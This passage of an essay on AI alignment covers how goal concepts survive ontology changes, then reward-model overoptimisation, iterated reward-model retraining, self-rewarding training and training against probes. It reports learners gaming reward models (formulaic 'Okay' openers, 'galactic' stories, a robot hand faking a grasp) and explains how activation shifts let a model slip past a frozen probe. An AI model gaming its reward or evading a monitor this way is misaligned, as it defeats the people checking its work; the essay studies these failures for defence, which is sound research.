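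Temperature is another of their examples, and it bears on de Blanc's worry. In a gas at equilibrium, an agent can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region, and distant regions are almost independent once the temperature is known. If the agent moves to a quantum ontology and can still explain why distant regions match, something in its new model must determine the temperature to a good approximation. The agent can therefore recover a goal about temperature in principle, whether or not the new model mentions atoms.

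The guarantee has several gaps for goal concepts. It requires both agents to make the same predictions about the two observables, but correcting a model often changes its predictions. Newton's "mass" should carry over for slow objects, where the old theory predicted correctly, but the theorem does not guarantee this for fast ones. It also does not determine how to extend a concept to cases outside the shared predictions, so it does not resolve the question about carbon-13 that Armstrong left open. For many pairs of observables, no useful natural latent exists. Where one does, the theorem shows that a translation is possible but does not provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

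It is also unclear how many of the things people care about are natural latents. Suppose a stone matters to its owner because it belonged to her grandmother. This can't be inferred from the two chips, so an agent could predict everything about them without having a variable for it. Consent may be similar in some cases, since a patient who understood what she agreed to can behave identically to one who did not. The result gives good reason to expect physical concepts such as temperature to survive a change of ontology, but much weaker reason to expect this of "harm" or "person".

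### When people revise their own values

So far the designers' values have stayed the same while the facts changed, but people also change what they value. The wiki entry *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, compares an artificial agent's crisis to a believer's loss of faith, and Pärnpuu develops the comparison. A devout Christian who stops believing may keep helping the poor, justifying it by a moral theory instead of the Bible, but may stop going to church. Her new picture of the world still contains churches and Sundays, so a map like de Blanc's would carry over the goal of attending church as readily as the goal of helping the poor. She chooses between them by asking which she still has reason to pursue.

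The main reason to keep a system's goal concepts fixed while its designers go through changes like this is that the old concepts give people something to measure change against. Suppose each update to a model changes its verdict on 2% of test cases, always in the same direction, and its developers raise an alarm if more than 3% have changed. If they compare each version only with the one before, ten updates can change 20% of the verdicts without an alarm, whereas comparing with the original would raise one at the second update. Pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness warn that changes of ontology could go unnoticed until something goes wrong, and a fixed reference makes that less likely.

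The best objection to checking a learned concept against a fixed copy of the original is that a difference between them shows change, not necessarily error. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A check against a fixed copy of its earlier concept would have flagged the correction just as it would have flagged a mistake. To tell which it was, people had to use knowledge and values that the old concept did not contain.

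That history is also an argument against fixing a concept. A system built in 1970 to reduce mental disorder, with that concept fixed, would have kept trying to cure people who were not ill. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) makes a milder argument against rules, which become difficult to maintain and update as values evolve and require deciding in advance which value takes priority when two conflict. The 2015 proposal in the first section, which would let the system judge proposed changes by its present values, does not help here because a system with a mistaken concept would judge the correction to be a loss.

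Defenders of fixed concepts can answer that the concept only needs protection from the model's own learning. People could still replace it when they revised their views, much as a legislature can amend a statute that officials may not rewrite. In 1973 the system's operators would have installed the new definition. I think this is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and agree about, provided they keep the power to make the change. It is weaker for mistakes that they overlook or dispute. Before the correction, most of those responsible for the definition did not think it was mistaken, and a system that had to wait for them would have done harm in the meantime. A system free to correct the concept on its own might have done better in that case, but its operators would have had no reliable way to tell its moral insight from drift.

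The harm from an error in the old concept therefore depends largely on how the concept is used. If developers use it only to decide which changes deserve a closer look, an error leads to some unnecessary reviews and may cause them to miss a few changes they should have examined. If the concept directs what the system does, the system actively pursues the error.

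## A fixed goal concept under stronger optimisation

A concept influences a system most strongly when training rewards the system for satisfying it. Many language models are trained this way. A frozen network (the evaluator) holds the goal concept and scores the answers of a model that keeps changing (the learner), and training reinforces whatever scores well. In earlier sections, damage to a concept was mostly a side effect of learning something else. Here, training pushes the learner towards answers that the evaluator rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

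### Reward models and their errors

The usual evaluator is a reward model, a network trained to score outputs as people would. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training fits a score r so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

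A reward model usually learns from answers written before the learner trains against it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accuracy on those answers does not guarantee accuracy later, because optimisation changes which answers the learner gives. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

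Selection also makes rare errors common. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that greatly inflates its score. A model that writes a single answer will rarely produce the flaw. But if it writes a thousand answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and it will probably keep a flawed one.

### The scaling law of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

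One method they used was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

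d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. True reward rises to a peak of 2.5 when d is 5, then falls back to zero when d is 10. Beyond that, the optimised system is worse than the model it started from, even if its score from the reward model is still rising. In general, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so doubling β to 0.2 halves both.

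With best-of-n sampling, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so nobody would reach this peak by sampling. If β were 0.2, about 1,400 answers would be enough to reach the peak. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues found a slightly different formula for it, d(α − β log d).

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in true quality, which the β term describes, mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. Random noise in the scores would not explain it. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real on average. More optimisation would then still help, but less than the scores suggest. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more labels also helped. Perhaps surprisingly, a learner with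 6 billion weights exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, but these were the only two sizes tested.

Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons.

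More recent work shows how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. When labels are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward for the smallest reward model. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance, which leaves open whether labels collected during training would do better.

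### Retraining between rounds

Gao and colleagues also predicted that if developers split a reinforcement learning run into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the final true reward would rise by βd log k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, with a gold model in place of human labellers. In each round, the latest learner wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled them, and a new reward model learned from the labels. With only the first reward model, true reward fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. With retrained reward models it stayed positive, even when each new one learned only from the newest labels. Those reward models had no more data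 than the first, so the benefit of fresh labels did not come only from having more data.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. The gains diminished, as the formula suggests, and levelled off after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Retraining the evaluator did not reliably repair a learner that had already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the latest learner instead of restarting from the original model, its average true reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds.

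In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead updated the reward model at every training step. Their learners solved mathematics problems. A program picked out a correct attempt by comparing final answers with the known solution, a language model rewrote that attempt to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score the correct version above the rewritten one. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of problems.

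| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

The fixed reward model made both learners much worse than before training. In the Qwen run, the reward jumped almost to its maximum at about the time accuracy collapsed. Updating the reward model prevented this, but the program alone did nearly as well, so most of the benefit probably came from having a reliable outside check.

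The reward model's test accuracy did not reveal its vulnerability to optimisation. Before training, it judged 89.4% of solutions correctly on a standard benchmark, more than any other verifier in the comparison. The updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout training. Two evaluators with almost the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand optimisation.

Retraining a reward model once may not stop a learner from exploiting it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counselling against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end. The researchers then added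 about 15,000 pairs illustrating the counselling model's bad habits to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a learner exploited it again, mostly in different ways.

This is good evidence that patching known errors leaves others in place, but weaker evidence against regular retraining. Baldo and colleagues chose the better answer in each new pair using the original reward model's scores and a list of known bad habits, not new human judgements. The retrained reward model then stayed fixed throughout the next run.

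### When the learner is also the judge

Updating an evaluator can make things worse. In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers, judges them and trains on those judgments. It uses the same weights to write and judge, so every update to the learner also changes the judge.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much a changing judge adds to the harm from wrong verdicts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety, with GPT-5 as the reference judge, and flipped some of the model's verdicts so that it agreed with GPT-5 on 72% of answers instead of 85%. After an identical first round, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points over the next two rounds if the judge kept changing, and by 0.1 points if it was frozen. When agreement started at 17%, quality fell by 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0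 points with the frozen one.

A changing judge was not always harmful. When no verdicts were flipped, quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. But an unreliable judge can train a worse learner, which then becomes a worse judge.

### Training against probes

A probe can also serve as the evaluator. In earlier sections, probes only monitored a model, so training did not reward the model for fooling them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, examines what happens when probes supply the training signal.

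For the harm experiments, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. Each of the 50 training steps works as follows:

1. The model answers a mix of harmful and harmless prompts.
2. A probe reads the activations at one layer and gives each token a score z, which is positive if the token seems harmful.
3. A low-rank update lowers the loss max(0, 1 + z), averaged over the tokens, which is zero only if every token is on the harmless side by a margin of at least 1. A penalty limits changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.
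4. Depending on the regime, the probe stays frozen, continues training from its present weights, or starts again from scratch.

Refitting always uses the same 1,500 stored texts, half of them labelled harmful. The labels stay fixed, and only the activations and the probe change.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Continuously updating the probes reduced harmfulness substantially and only slightly weakened other abilities. Retraining the probes from scratch gave similar results. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, continuously updated probes for dishonesty raised the model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. Using several linear probes at once gave the best result.

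Training can defeat a frozen probe by shifting the model's activations. Suppose harmful texts have an activation of 2, harmless ones have 0, and the probe flags anything above 1. If training subtracts 3 from every activation, harmful texts are at −1 and the probe flags nothing. Later layers can add the 3 back, so the model's answers need not change. A refitted probe would move its threshold to −2 and flag the harmful texts again. This is the shift across a frozen boundary mentioned earlier. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees to follow the activations.

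Refitting probably works because the learner cannot alter the stored texts. Shifting all the activations then lowers the loss only briefly, so the learner has to write text that looks less like the harmful examples.

Only the updated and retrained probes remained informative as training signals, but the concept remained readable in all three regimes. In models trained against a single linear probe, a fresh probe detected harm with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. In the regime where probes were retrained from scratch, the concept became harder to read in some later layers. These tests used stored texts, so they show that the models still distinguish harm when they read it, but they are weaker evidence about whether a probe would catch harm in what the trained models write.

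The improvement in harmfulness is also less impressive than it looks from the score. At the selected checkpoints, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Some answers reinterpreted the request, such as one that gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" in response to a question about making a bomb, and many were broken text, particularly from Mistral. A probe for harm penalises harmful answers without specifying what a good answer would be. The honesty results do not have this problem, because the answers stayed coherent. The researchers leave open whether either result would hold under stronger optimisation.

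### What each kind of evaluator keeps fixed

Freezing a reward model lets designers audit the exact evaluator that will guide the learner. The model takes text as input, so it gives a particular answer the same score throughout training. But an audit covers only the answers designers think to test, and the learner may produce others. Any error they miss also remains exploitable for as long as training continues.

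A frozen probe offers less assurance, because its output on the same text can change whenever the learner's activations change. An audit done before training may therefore soon be out of date.

An updated evaluator can close gaps as the learner exposes them. The source of its labels determines whether it also drifts with the learner away from the intended concept. In the experiments where updating helped most clearly, the labels came from a gold model, an answer-checking program or stored texts, all outside the learner. In self-rewarding training, the learner produced the labels itself, and errors grew. The experiments differ in many other ways, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison with a frozen judge supports this explanation.

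Fixed labels also have gaps, because the 1,500 texts used to refit the probes cover only the kinds of harm that someone included. If the learner finds a new kind, the probe may not recognise it even after refitting on the same texts. Refitting will also preserve any mistake in the concept that the labels reflect.

### Combining fixed and updated evaluators

The simplest combination keeps a fixed evaluator out of training and uses it to decide when to stop. Baldo and colleagues' results suggest how much this could achieve. On an outside benchmark of counselling, the learner peaked at 3.69 but averaged only 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while its reward kept rising. Their own method averaged 3.84 over the same period, so stopping at the peak would have achieved about two thirds of that method's advantage in counselling, and about 60% in creative writing. Both figures are slightly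 too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates the peak. An outside evaluator is also reliable only if developers do not train against it.

Baldo and colleagues' method keeps the fixed reward model as the main signal and adds penalties that change during training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers and may describe one bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. Another model checks each new answer for the listed habits, and the method subtracts half a point for each one found. In creative writing, this raised the average benchmark score over the last quarter of training from 56.0 to 60.8. The penalties are written in ordinary language, so they are easier to audit than a retrained network. But the method can penalise only habits that have already appeared and that the language model identifies as bad.

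Training can also use old and new evaluators together. Wolf and colleagues tried rewarding each answer with the lowest score that any reward model so far had given it. If an old model scores an answer 3 and a new one scores it −1, the learner receives −1, so an exploit works only if every model scores it highly. With the larger of two sizes of reward model, this did almost as well as pooling all the labels. Like the veto by an old column in a progressive network, it also keeps old mistakes, because if the first reward model wrongly gives a good answer a low score, the learner will always receive a low reward for it.

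A frozen copy of the original judge could instead serve only as an alarm, like the fixed reference in the previous section. If retraining gradually made the judge more lenient, people could review the answers that only the copy flags. None of these experiments tested such an alarm. It would work better with judges that read text than with probes, since a frozen probe may stop flagging answers just because the activations have shifted.

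If the learner and the judge have to share weights, developers can try to protect the judge from the learner's updates. Zhu and colleagues remove the part of each update that lies along directions the judge's verdicts are sensitive to, and report that this makes self-rewarding training considerably more robust. The method resembles PLATE, which confines updates to directions that old inputs barely use. Both methods are approximate.

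Fresh human labels on the learner's latest answers are the most direct way to close new gaps. The best evidence for them is still indirect, because Wolf and colleagues used a gold model in place of human labellers. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, but people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More labels of the same kind would have taught the reward model to repeat the labellers' mistake. The labellers would have needed better information to correct it, such as a second camera showing that the hand was not touching the ball.
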